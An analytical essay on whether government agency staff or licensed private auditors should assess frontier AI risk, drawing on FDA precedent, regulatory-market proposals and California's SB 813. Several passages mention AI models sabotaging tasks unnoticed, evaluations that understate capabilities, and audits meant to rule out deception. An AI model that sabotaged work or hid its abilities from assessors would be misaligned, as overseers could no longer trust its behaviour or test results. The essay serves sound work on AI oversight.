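# Private Auditors or Agency Staff: Who Should Assess AI Risk for Regulators

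## What an AI assessment involves and who can carry it out

An AI assessment is an attempt to find out what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, and whether the company that built it keeps the risks under control. The most contested assessments are those of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Their developers test them before release, sometimes with outside help. A regulator that wants evidence beyond the developer's own claims can assign its own employees to assess the system (agency assessment) or rely on private auditors, which are non-government organizations that check companies' products and practices, usually for profit. It can also divide the work between them.

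Older industries divide auditing between public and private bodies in different ways. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine high-risk auditing regimes, most of them American. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in every stage of the audit. For the annual reports of listed companies, private parties carry out most of the steps. The study recorded who does what but did not measure which regime works best, so it cannot by itself show what would suit AI.

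NTIA, the US telecommunications policy agency, concluded in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that AI companies' own assessments were at the time more mature than outside ones and drew on better access. It still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because companies may be more forgiving when they examine themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organization Humane Intelligence, said that in the usual practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", in a keynote that appears in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

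### Evaluation and audit

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might give Claude Opus 4, a frontier model that Anthropic released in 2025, a programming job with a chance to sabotage the result unnoticed, and count how often it does so. They can complete this measurement without deciding whether the rate they found is acceptable.

An audit checks a product, practice or claim against a stated criterion and ends in a conclusion. Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, and asked METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models, to review it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that METR examined the company's methodology, evaluation results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards. The reviewers had to consider whether all of this material, not just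 the evaluation results, supported the company's account of the risk. METR also read an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

That review resembled an audit in many ways, but it lacked an agreed standard. A financial auditor compares a company's books with accounting rules. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier models. They add that developers often word their safety claims too vaguely for anyone to confirm them.

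*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, describes a standard that sets the pressure a water pipe must withstand, along with a method for testing it. A laboratory applies the method and gets a figure. Someone then decides whether the figure meets the requirement, and someone issues an attestation, the formal statement on which a buyer or regulator relies. A test can serve as the basis for an attestation but does not include one. With frontier models, assessors can often produce a figure, but they mostly lack a set requirement to compare it with. The figure may also be unreliable. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the US advocacy group the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), warns that evaluations which reliably measure what assessors intend are notoriously hard to construct.

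The difference matters in practice because regulators can attach consequences to a conclusion more easily than to a measurement. In an earlier report, CDT (2025) listed required fixes and control over market access among the actions that an assessment against a defined standard can trigger.

Elsewhere, people use these terms loosely. Stein and colleagues use "audit" for the whole field, including exploratory evaluations. In certification, "evaluation" means selecting what to examine and determining the result. The EU railway agency (ERA) reproduces this definition in its glossary entry *Evaluation*.

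### The three tasks

Stein and colleagues divide any assessment into three tasks: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Their example is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or exercises on which assessors score a model. Developing the method means choosing or writing questions that match the risk, which for biological weapons takes biologists as well as engineers. Collecting the evidence means preparing the questions, connecting the testing software to the model and recording the scores, which can take substantial engineering work. Judging the evidence means reading the scores, deciding whether more tests or corrections to the model are needed, and writing the report.

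These tasks can be split among several organizations. In the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, public bodies and private parties both help develop the checks, public bodies and the operators' own staff collect the evidence, and public bodies judge it. For radio-frequency devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors. For a frontier model, government scientists with security clearances could write the questions, the developer could run them on its own machines, and a private auditor could grade the answers.

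An outside assessor may also do much less than the phrase "third-party assessment" suggests. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes some assessors who test a safety conclusion by a different method, and others who design a specialized test for the developer or provide extra staff during a busy period. Assessors in the second role help develop tests and collect evidence, but the developer still judges the results.

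Each task can go wrong in a different way. A narrow set of tests can miss the worst risk. During collection, the tested model may differ from the one customers receive, or may have been trained on the test questions, and a weak attempt to draw out its abilities will make it look safer than it is. Whoever judges the results can soften the wording. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set their own metrics and to confirm that the tested system matches the deployed one. If the developer picks the tests, an impartial judge gives the regulator less assurance than it may think.

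### Four ways to choose and pay the assessor

The company being assessed is called the auditee. In the auditee-pays arrangement, it chooses and pays its assessor. Alternatively, the regulator can appoint the private auditor, a common fund can pay the auditor's fee, or the regulator can send its own staff.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who sees the evidence | Who decides |
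|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee-pays | The auditee | The auditee | The auditor, as far as its contract allows | The auditor reaches a finding; the auditee acts on it unless the law gives a regulator that power |
| Private auditor appointed by the regulator | The regulator | The auditee or the public budget | The auditor, and the regulator if its rules provide for that | The auditor reaches a finding; the regulator acts on it |
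| Private auditor paid from a common fund | The fund's administrator or the regulator | The industry as a whole, through a levy | The auditor; the administrator or regulator receives the report | The auditor reaches a finding; the regulator acts on it where it has the power |
| Agency staff | The agency | Taxpayers or industry fees | The agency's employees | The agency |

These are pure types, and the party that chooses the auditor need not be the one that pays. A regulator can choose the auditor and have the auditee pay. A fund can pay while the auditee chooses, but the auditor would then still have a reason to please the auditee. Stein and colleagues argue that an auditor hoping to be hired again has a reason to be lenient if the auditee selects it, and a reason to do good work if a public body appoints it. They concede that this is the ideal, since many publicly appointed auditors have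 conflicts of interest, for instance because they also sell consulting services.

Philanthropy and payments from developers currently fund AI assessors. Besides levies and pools under a regulator's control, Brundage and colleagues consider payment by insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk, and by business customers in high-stakes sectors. They do not recommend any one of these options over the others because there is little evidence on how they perform.

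The last column of the table covers decisions about what the evidence shows and about what happens to the product. A private auditor can make the first kind, but the auditee makes the second unless a law or contract gives someone else the power to order a fix or hold back a release. Miranda Bogen, director of CDT's AI Governance Lab, has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

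### Independence, competence and access

Stein and colleagues define an assessor as independent when it has no conflicts of interest and works in the public interest. Competence is skill and experience in the kind of audit at hand. Access is the extent to which the assessor can reach the evidence it needs, including data, technology, offices and staff. Stein and colleagues treat resources (people, money and computing power) separately, since an expert team may be too small for the job.

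A developer's internal safety team usually has the necessary knowledge and access but lacks independence. A university group that tests the public version of a chatbot may be independent and highly skilled, but it has only black-box access, which means it can put questions to the model and read the answers. White-box access, which extends to the model's internal workings, still would not show the group how the company makes its release decisions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and interview staff for that purpose. An agency may have a legal mandate and security clearances but too few employees who know how to test a model.

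Fixing one shortage therefore leaves the others in place. A lead auditor can improve competence by bringing in specialists in biology or computer security, and a legislature can improve access by compelling a developer to open its files, but neither step makes the auditor independent. The British technology ministry, DSIT, lists quality, skills and information access as separate challenges for the private market in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*.

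How much anyone should rely on a finding also depends on the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for frontier AI audits. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the first level and think the top two are not yet feasible.

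### Profit, conflicts of interest and dependence

A profit motive alone gives an auditor no reason to favour the auditee. If a regulator assigns a firm's audits and an industry levy pays for them, the firm makes money by getting more assignments from the regulator.

A conflict of interest is a stake in the outcome that gives an assessor reason to slant a finding. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, and an evaluator who holds such shares has a conflict even at a non-profit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and would have everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. They would not exclude all shareholders, because that might leave too few qualified people.

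An assessor depends on the auditee when it needs something the auditee can withhold, often money. Many assessors are small organizations, which makes them vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they examine, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Other professions treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Because there are so few frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI auditors could easily stay below those levels.

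An assessor that takes no payment may still need the developer's cooperation to see the next model. Brundage and colleagues describe an implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could end the relationship. Some groups feel this pressure less than others. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote that exclusion from official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat" to the group.

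A rule that only non-profits may audit would remove the profit motive but would not reduce auditors' dependence on the developers they audit. Paying auditors from a common fund would make them less financially dependent on any one developer, but an auditor that needs the developer's permission to see each new model would remain open to pressure until it had a right of access.

### The position in December 2026

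Outside testing of frontier models in the United States remains mostly voluntary. Six companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls and audits, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Bills for mandatory federal audits have yet to become law, but Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, as Tam notes in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules. California has chosen to regulate who may conduct AI audits but does not require developers to get one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Public bodies also test models, including the UK's AI Security Institute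 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nine countries and the European Commission have joined an international network, set up in 2024, that coordinates this work.

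## The case for assessment by the agency's own staff

People who want public employees to assess frontier models worry mainly that private auditors depend on their clients for business. They think a regulator should not have to rely on such auditors when a wrong assessment could lead to many deaths. But they can accept outside reviewers for lower-risk products, and they can let developers and contractors run most of the tests, as long as officials judge the evidence on severe risks.

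### The argument from conflict of interest

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

1. An auditor loses business by failing an auditee that chooses and pays it.
2. When an auditor wrongly passes a dangerous product, most of the harm falls on third parties.
3. Fines and damage to the auditor's reputation come too late, and are too small, to outweigh the business it would lose by being strict.
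4. Judgement on severe risks should therefore rest with people whose pay does not depend on the result.

The policy analyst Keller Scholl makes the first three of these claims about AI in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. He is criticizing a plan from Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, under which the government would set safety outcomes for AI systems and license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to check whether systems achieve them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a competitive marketplace that developers may choose to enter. Those that do would get a trusted mark and more legal certainty, which Scholl describes as partial protection from some kinds of liability. An IVO that let standards slip could lose its licence.

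Scholl expects developers to pick the fastest and cheapest IVO. An IVO that tested for more than the government's minimum would take longer and cost more, and its client could go elsewhere, as banks did before 2008 when a credit rating agency refused them a top rating. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar market in which the private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer and still keep it as a client. Scholl complains that Fathom dropped this feature, so an IVO could punish a developer only by giving up the income from that client.

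Scholl contrasts buyers of AI with buyers of buildings. A builder may want a lax fire code, but the buyer wants a strict one because the buyer's property could burn. Some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly checked model because they would get more features without bearing the full risk. If a model helped someone make a weapon, the victims might never have used it. Regulators therefore cannot rely on customers to push auditors to be strict, as customers sometimes do in other markets.

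Scholl's evidence on penalties comes from finance. He puts the fine paid by the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, at $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after its client Enron collapsed, but Scholl says governments have since chosen not to put large accounting firms out of business, because so few remain. He writes that penalties for the rating agencies took about a decade to arrive and never threatened the firms' survival.

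A simple inequality shows how the premises fit together. Let F be the profit an auditor expects from a client's future business, and q the probability that a fail would drive the client away. Let L be the auditor's loss if a wrong pass comes to light, p the probability that it does, and d a discount for the delay. An auditor that cares only about profit gains from a wrong pass when

q × F > p × d × L.

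Suppose, using invented figures, that the client is worth $10 million to the auditor and a fail would drive it away half the time. Failing the client then costs the auditor an average of $5 million. If a wrong pass has a 10% chance of costing the auditor $20 million ten years later, the expected loss is $2 million, or about $1.2 million today at a 5% discount rate, so the auditor makes more money by wrongly passing the client. This comparison leaves out the harm to the public, so the auditor's choice would be the same whether that harm came to $1 million or $100 billion. A court could try to make the auditor pay for all of the harm, but a firm cannot pay more than it and its insurers have.

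Whether clients leave strict auditors is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by market. A developer would gain little by switching if every IVO had to run the same tests. The size and timing of penalties and the share of the harm that outsiders bear are empirical questions too. The conclusion also depends on a value judgement about how much risk of bias a regulator should tolerate. Scholl supports the factual premises with well-known failures, which show that paid auditors can go easy on a client but not how often they do.

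Even if all the premises hold, they count only against auditors that depend on the companies they audit. If the regulator assigned auditors at random, q would fall to zero. Scholl replies that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to make IVOs better at measuring safety. That is a serious problem for Fathom's design, but it is no reason to expect a randomly assigned auditor to be biased. Scholl does not propose using agency staff, and anyone who prefers them to a randomly assigned auditor needs further reasons.

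### The FDA as a model

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is the fullest attempt to supply those reasons. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote it for the British research institute after interviewing 20 experts and reviewing the literature. They looked at how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical products. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the agency itself must approve a new device in Class III, the highest, before a company can sell it. Stein and Dunlop argue that foundation models, their term for general-purpose models such as GPT-4, are at least as complex as Class III devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous.

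They describe the FDA's assessments as "independent and not reliant on input from private auditors who may have profit incentives". They argue that because safety standards for foundation models are unclear and assessors have to explore, "these assessments should not be guided by profit incentives". Vague standards matter to their case because they leave more room for profit to influence an assessment. A laboratory that tests a water pipe against a set pressure has little room to favour the manufacturer, but an assessor exploring a new model decides what to look for and when to stop, and can stop early without breaking any rule.

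For the less severe risks of Class II devices, they write, "the FDA is supported by accredited external reviewers", meaning private bodies that the agency has approved to do a defined part of its review. Their precedent therefore already includes private assessors, though not for the most dangerous products.

Even for Class III devices, the agency does not do all the work. The Ada Lovelace Institute illustrates the process with an imaginary program that guides a robotic arm to a vein to take blood:

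- The developer proposes a trial, and the FDA approves its design and the outcomes it will measure.
- A contractor hired by the developer tests the program on 50 patients at each of 15 sites, with a target of 98% accuracy.
- Specialist FDA staff review the data. They can inspect records and sites, ask for more evidence or consult an advisory committee before they approve or refuse the product.
- Once the product is on sale, officials check a 1% sample of patient data every six months. After a safety incident they inspect the company's facilities and internal emails.

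The agency has a say in the method and makes the judgement, while private parties collect most of the evidence. Stein and Dunlop think a regulator can produce most of the evidence itself only in industries that are not complex. For AI, they recommend compulsory third-party audits before release, with the results going to a regulator that can examine the underlying evidence and refuse approval.

Under the FDA's rules, the developer must prove that the product is safe. In an interview with Hendrix in *An FDA for AI?* (2023), Dunlop contrasted this with the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), which had secured early access to models but had to find the dangers itself. An agency in that position needs enough skill to discover a hidden flaw, whereas one that can demand proof may refuse a product simply because the developer's evidence is weak.

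The evidence for preferring officials is weaker than the proposal might suggest. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that companies' audits of themselves, and audits by contractors they hire, have consistently been of lower quality than audits by governments or accredited third parties. That finding supports accredited private auditors as much as agencies. The institute also claims, citing accounting research, that oversight finds more and larger problems when it does not depend on industry for money or expertise, especially where standards are vague. No one had tested this on foundation models. Stein and Dunlop acknowledge that they interviewed few people, many of whom may have strongly favoured the FDA's approach.

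### Whether the model fits general-purpose AI

A second study of the FDA, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), was more guarded. The AI Now Institute, a US research institute, brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and journalists for the study, which focused on drug regulation. It took no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency. When asked whether there should be an FDA for AI, many participants answered "No, at least not in that exact form."

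Their main difficulty was with general-purpose models. A drug company and the FDA can agree in advance on an outcome to measure, such as lower blood pressure in patients with a given disease. Nobody can list all the uses of a foundation model or say in advance which outcomes would prove it safe and effective. The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review works best on finished applications, such as a system for a particular medical task. It suggests that financial regulation, which has methods for dealing with risks that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide for the underlying model.

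The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts much of this but wants an approval stage for the model itself as well as for risky uses, because a dangerous ability can spread to thousands of applications once a model is on the market. The regulator would first demand openness and exploratory evidence, then set firm thresholds. Until then, officials would have to decide without a clear standard, which makes their independence more valuable but their errors harder to detect.

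### Legal powers and secret information

If an auditee holds back a file, a private auditor can complain, qualify its conclusion or resign. The FDA has legal powers to demand evidence and inspect premises. In the interview with Hendrix, Merlin Stein said that some people he had spoken to in the medical field were partly scared of the agency because it could see so much.

The AI Now Institute lists powers that other US agencies hold and an AI regulator might need. Enforcement agencies can issue subpoenas and civil investigative demands, which compel a company to hand over documents or testify. The Federal Trade Commission can also study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. A legislature could give private auditors a right of access too, but a public authority would still have to enforce it if a company refused.

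A regulator's strongest power is control over whether a product can be sold. According to the AI Now Institute, companies have the most reason to cooperate with the FDA before approval, when they cannot yet earn anything from the product, and the agency's influence drops sharply afterwards. A law could require a private certificate before sale instead of an official approval. But if developers chose who issued it, they could still go to the most lenient issuer, and the certificate would be worth much more to them because they could not sell without it.

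Officials may also be better placed to handle state secrets. An assessor may need to compare a model's answers with classified knowledge to judge whether they give useful help with a weapon. Government scientists with security clearances can do this without passing the information to a company. The Ada Lovelace Institute also cites national security as a reason for public oversight of foundation models, though its examples are cyberattacks and disinformation. The advantage is limited, because governments also grant clearances to employees of private contractors.

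### Public accountability and learning

Agency officials answer to elected politicians and the courts, so the public can demand reasons from them that a private auditor, bound by a confidentiality clause, might give only to its client. Since 2007, US law has required the FDA to share the analysis behind its approvals of new drugs. The AI Now Institute adds that the agency's staff analyse company data independently and sometimes contradict the company's conclusions. However, the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the FDA releases only a summary of safety and efficacy after approval, although it has access to trial data and, in some cases, internal emails.

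One argument for using agency staff is that they learn from the reviews they conduct. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the FDA may start with a broad requirement, such as that a drug should not harm the body. Officials learn from the exploratory evidence developers submit, and the agency then sets more exact requirements, such as how quickly the drug must leave the body. If private firms did these reviews, much of the knowledge would stay with those firms, and the agency might struggle to write good standards or to notice when an auditor had done poor work.

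The FDA built up its expertise over more than a century, often after disasters. In 1937 a medicine containing an untested toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In the interview with Hendrix, Merlin Stein said that AI regulators do not have a hundred years and should start quickly. But an agency that starts now will make its first decisions when it has the least experience, and if those decisions concern the most capable models, its mistakes could do serious harm.

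### Why a public salary does not guarantee independence

Salaried agency staff don't risk losing their next fee over an unwelcome finding. They can still have other reasons to please the industry, and the AI Now Institute found several at the FDA. By one 2022 estimate, company fees funded 65% of the agency's work. The agency negotiates these fees with the industry for five years at a time and reports to companies on how it spent the money and whether it met its deadlines. Agency jobs also pay less than industry jobs, so officials who hope to move to industry have a reason to stay on good terms with possible employers. Strict rules against such moves can make it harder to hire able people.

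A further problem specific to an AI agency is that it would probably need large amounts of computing power to run tests, and the main American suppliers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, sell AI products that the agency would have to oversee.

Politicians can also put pressure on officials. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, had argued that independent verifiers could insulate facts from politics. Scholl answers that vaccines are safe, yet the facts have not protected them from political attack. This objection applies at least as strongly to a public agency whose leaders owe their jobs to politicians. The AI Now Institute notes that disputes during the Covid-19 pandemic led some people to propose making the FDA more independent of the government of the day.

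Defenders of agency assessment can reply that these pressures are weaker than a client's threat to change auditors. The FDA's fees are compulsory, and a company that dislikes a reviewer cannot take its application to a rival agency. The reviewer earns the same salary whether the application is approved or refused. On this view, the industry can press for faster reviews and a friendlier attitude, but it has less influence over any single finding. Whether this makes the findings more accurate is an empirical question that cannot be settled by pointing out who pays the assessor.

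## The case for licensed private auditors

Supporters of private auditors accept that an audit firm may be lenient with a client, so they want the government to license the firms, check their results and revoke the licences of any that lower their standards. They also doubt that an agency could keep up with AI on its own, because officials make rules slowly and struggle to recruit leading engineers.

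### Regulatory markets

The fullest plan of this kind is Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which they had outlined in an earlier preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The law journal *Jurimetrics* published an updated version of the 2023 paper in 2026.

Hadfield and Clark think lawmakers cannot easily turn a demand for fair or safe AI into technical requirements. Most governments therefore rely on standards bodies, whose committees consist largely of engineers from the companies that will use the standards. These bodies often leave the hardest part undone. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, tells a business to set objectives such as fairness, but the business decides what counts as fair and how to measure it. Hadfield and Clark also object on democratic grounds. Everyone agrees that a boiler should not explode, but how much bias or risk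 a society should accept is a political choice. Their plan leaves that choice to elected governments and gives the technical work to private firms:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Private regulators, which may be for-profit or non-profit, apply for a licence. They have to show that their methods achieve the outcomes.
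3. The law requires each company in the industry to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The company can choose its regulator and later switch.
4. The private regulator sets requirements for the company and monitors it. With the government's authority, it can also impose fines.
5. The government keeps checking results. It can suspend a licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

A private regulator in this plan does more than an auditor because it also makes and enforces rules. Every licence holder has to achieve the outcomes the government sets, so Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency rather than leniency.

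They illustrate the plan with biological weapons. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find ways of getting harmful answers out of them. A group of experts decides who gets a licence by judging whether an applicant's tests justify high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins, even if they used the best known attacks. The experts also decide what "high confidence" means and revise their view as methods improve.

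This example shows that the plan is much harder to run for catastrophic risks. A government can count accidents among the cars that each private regulator oversees, but it can't wait to count biological attacks, so officials have to judge the quality of the tests instead. That requires some of the expertise that the plan was meant to buy from private firms. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still have to hire technical experts, though perhaps fewer.

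### Speed, pay, specialization and competition

A private regulator can change its tests without waiting for a legislature. Hadfield and Clark think this matters because AI companies release new systems much faster than governments write rules. But their account of China suggests that public bodies can also move quickly. Chinese standards officials turned the country's 2023 rules on generative AI into specific tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Hadfield and Clark caution that nobody yet knows how these tests affect the quality and cost of the models.

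The argument about pay concerns investment as well as salaries. Hadfield and Clark cite a 2024 estimate that only 2% of AI research deals with safety. They want engineers to be able to leave AI companies and start businesses that develop better tests, funded by investors who can afford to back several approaches and see some fail. They think a government that hired the same engineers would still not give them the incentives or support to invent new tools. "This is just not what the public sector is good at," they write. They offer little evidence for this claim, and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute already test frontier models.

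Private regulators could also specialize. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven that oversee facial recognition. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one asks jury-like panels whether the system treats different groups fairly. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts, and a company picks one licensed in the markets it wants to enter. Countries would not have to agree on a common rule, which is often impossible. Governments began trying to harmonize their medical device rules in 1992 and failed after 20 years.

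The argument from competition is harder to apply to frontier AI. Competition requires each private regulator to have several clients and a real risk of losing them to a rival with better methods. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three developers could not support such a market. They also want companies to be able to switch regulators easily, but a developer could use that freedom to punish a regulator for being strict.

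Auditors therefore have to fear losing their licence more than losing a client. If the government has licensed only three firms, officials may hesitate to close one and leave the industry with two, as Scholl says they have with the large accounting firms. Hadfield and Clark also warn about weak supervision, citing two cases. Before the 2008 financial crisis, no public body formally oversaw the credit rating agencies. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator had too little money to supervise the work it had delegated.

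Hadfield and Clark point out that a government might find it easier to supervise five or ten private regulators than 1,000 AI companies. That would save a lot of work in a crowded industry such as AI for hiring. The advantage would disappear in frontier AI, where an agency might have as many auditors to supervise as developers.

### Fathom and the separation of facts from politics

Fathom's plan is broadly similar, but developers can choose whether to take part. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, argues that independent verification separates facts from politics. Elected officials would decide the outcomes they want, and the verifier would report whether a system achieves them. A new government could change the goal but could not order the verifier to report a different result. It might, however, be able to pressure the head of an agency.

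Even leaving aside Scholl's reply about vaccines, the separation would be incomplete because many of the technical choices involve values. An assessor who tests a hiring system for bias must choose among several statistical measures, and Hadfield and Clark object to leaving such choices to engineers, since courts and legislatures normally settle what counts as discrimination. A verifier faces the same difficulty when deciding how much confidence is enough for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

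Politicians could also threaten to withdraw the verifier's licence. Freedman's argument is therefore stronger if the law limits the reasons for withdrawal and lets the verifier appeal to a court. But if a licence is very hard to withdraw, the government will also find it hard to remove a lax verifier.

### When auditors have a reason to look for danger

A licensed auditor could do the minimum and hope nothing goes wrong. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model of a regulatory market to find out which government rewards would prevent this.

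In the model, each private regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing, which lowers its profit by 1 unit. In the main example, a regulator that invests has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and one that does not invest never catches any. The AI companies see which kind of regulator they face and then decide whether to neglect safety. A company that does so can reach the market sooner, but it risks a disaster, and if caught it has to slow down to half the speed of a safe company. The government cannot tell the two kinds of regulator apart in advance.

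Bova and colleagues compare two rewards for regulators. A "bounty" goes to a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" reward goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from one that missed an unsafe company it should have caught.

Suppose the reward is worth 1.2 units and companies behave safely only when they face a good regulator:

| Reward | Profit of a regulator that invests | Profit of a regulator that does not |
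|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1, because its clients behave safely and it has nobody to catch | 0, because it catches nobody and spends nothing |
| Vigilant | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0, because it misses unsafe clients and loses the reward |

Good regulators lose money under a bounty because they deter unsafe behaviour, whereas under the vigilant reward, investment is profitable as long as the reward exceeds its cost.

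Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. They focused on cases where companies would rather take risks but society would be better off if they didn't. The regulators stopped investing when offered bounties, and the companies remained unsafe. With vigilant rewards, many regulators invested and unsafe behaviour fell, but some persisted because some regulators grew complacent once companies were behaving well.

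Governments should be careful about how they rate auditors. If an auditor's reputation and future work depended on how many dangerous models it had caught, the rating would reward each catch, and an auditor whose clients had all become safer would look like a failure.

The model also compares private regulators with a government that does the testing itself. When both detect unsafe companies equally well, the government prevents more unsafe behaviour. Private regulators do better overall because they slow down fewer companies whose risks are worth taking. But Bova and colleagues find that slowing these companies unnecessarily matters little once an AI disaster would do enough harm to outsiders. The main advantage of private regulators in the model is therefore weakest for the catastrophic risks that worry supporters of agency assessment.

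The model assumes that officials and private firms detect dangers at the same rate, so it can't show which are better at finding them. It also leaves out collusion between regulators and their clients. The vigilant reward works only if the government can discover what a private regulator missed, so the government needs its own means of monitoring AI companies. The small number of frontier developers is also a problem. In a peer-reviewed version of the study, Bova (2024) found that the rewards were less effective with about ten AI companies than with 50, although reducing the number of auditors to ten made no difference.

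### Assurance levels and rules on conflicts of interest

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 report by Brundage and colleagues, focuses more on what private auditors should see and how to keep them honest. It calls for a mix of for-profit and non-profit auditors, partly so that the public does not have to rely entirely on the government's technical expertise and speed. Auditors would check four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

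The four assurance levels tell readers how far they can trust an audit:

- At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly reports on a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the minimum for all frontier developers.
- At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less of the company's word on trust and looks at risk across the whole company. They want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon.
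- At level 3, the auditor takes still less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems and internal processes.
- At level 4, the auditor has enough access to rule out deception that would change the conclusion.

The higher the level, the more access the auditor needs to the model's internal workings, the training process, staff, and records of governance and computing use. To protect secrets, only a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive files, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could summarize the material for them. An audit would no longer be valid once the facts behind it changed, for example if the company altered the model.

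A licence might guarantee little at present. A regulator that accepted a level 1 audit, even from a fully independent auditor, would still be relying largely on information the developer had selected.

Several of the proposed rules deal with conflicts of interest. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. People who moved between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction, would have to observe a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. A company could correct factual errors in a draft but should not unduly influence the conclusions. These rules would still allow the company to pay the auditor, so Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.

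One proposal would put a non-profit "auditor of auditors" in charge of enforcement, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed US companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. The audited company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full audit report. The public might get only a summary or a redacted version.

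*Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors who work for METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test AI systems or other products and could gain business from compulsory audits. Its proposals would require auditors to disclose this kind of interest, though the interest does not make the proposals wrong.

### What governments have adopted

California has come closest to Fathom's plan. Fathom sponsored SB 813, which AI safety groups supported and technology trade associations opposed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2026 together with AB 1405, a law on registering AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

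The enacted SB 813 omits the liability protection in its earlier drafts, which appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In an early draft, a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a state-approved private body had certified its AI system. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can still present the audit as evidence, but because a favourable report is worth less in court, it has less reason to buy an audit or look for a lenient auditor.

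By 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set the requirements for becoming an IVO and the grounds for losing that status, which include conflicts of interest, misleading statements in audit reports and weak cybersecurity. A June 2026 draft would also have created a commission to write safety standards for AI systems. The final law instead requires the agency to consider existing standards and each IVO to propose its own tests and methods. California will therefore license auditors without first setting the safety outcomes that Hadfield and Clark's plan depends on.

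SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. A developer that wants an audit chooses its own IVO and can pay it market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. The report does not have to include the IVO's findings about each client, so the state may not learn them.

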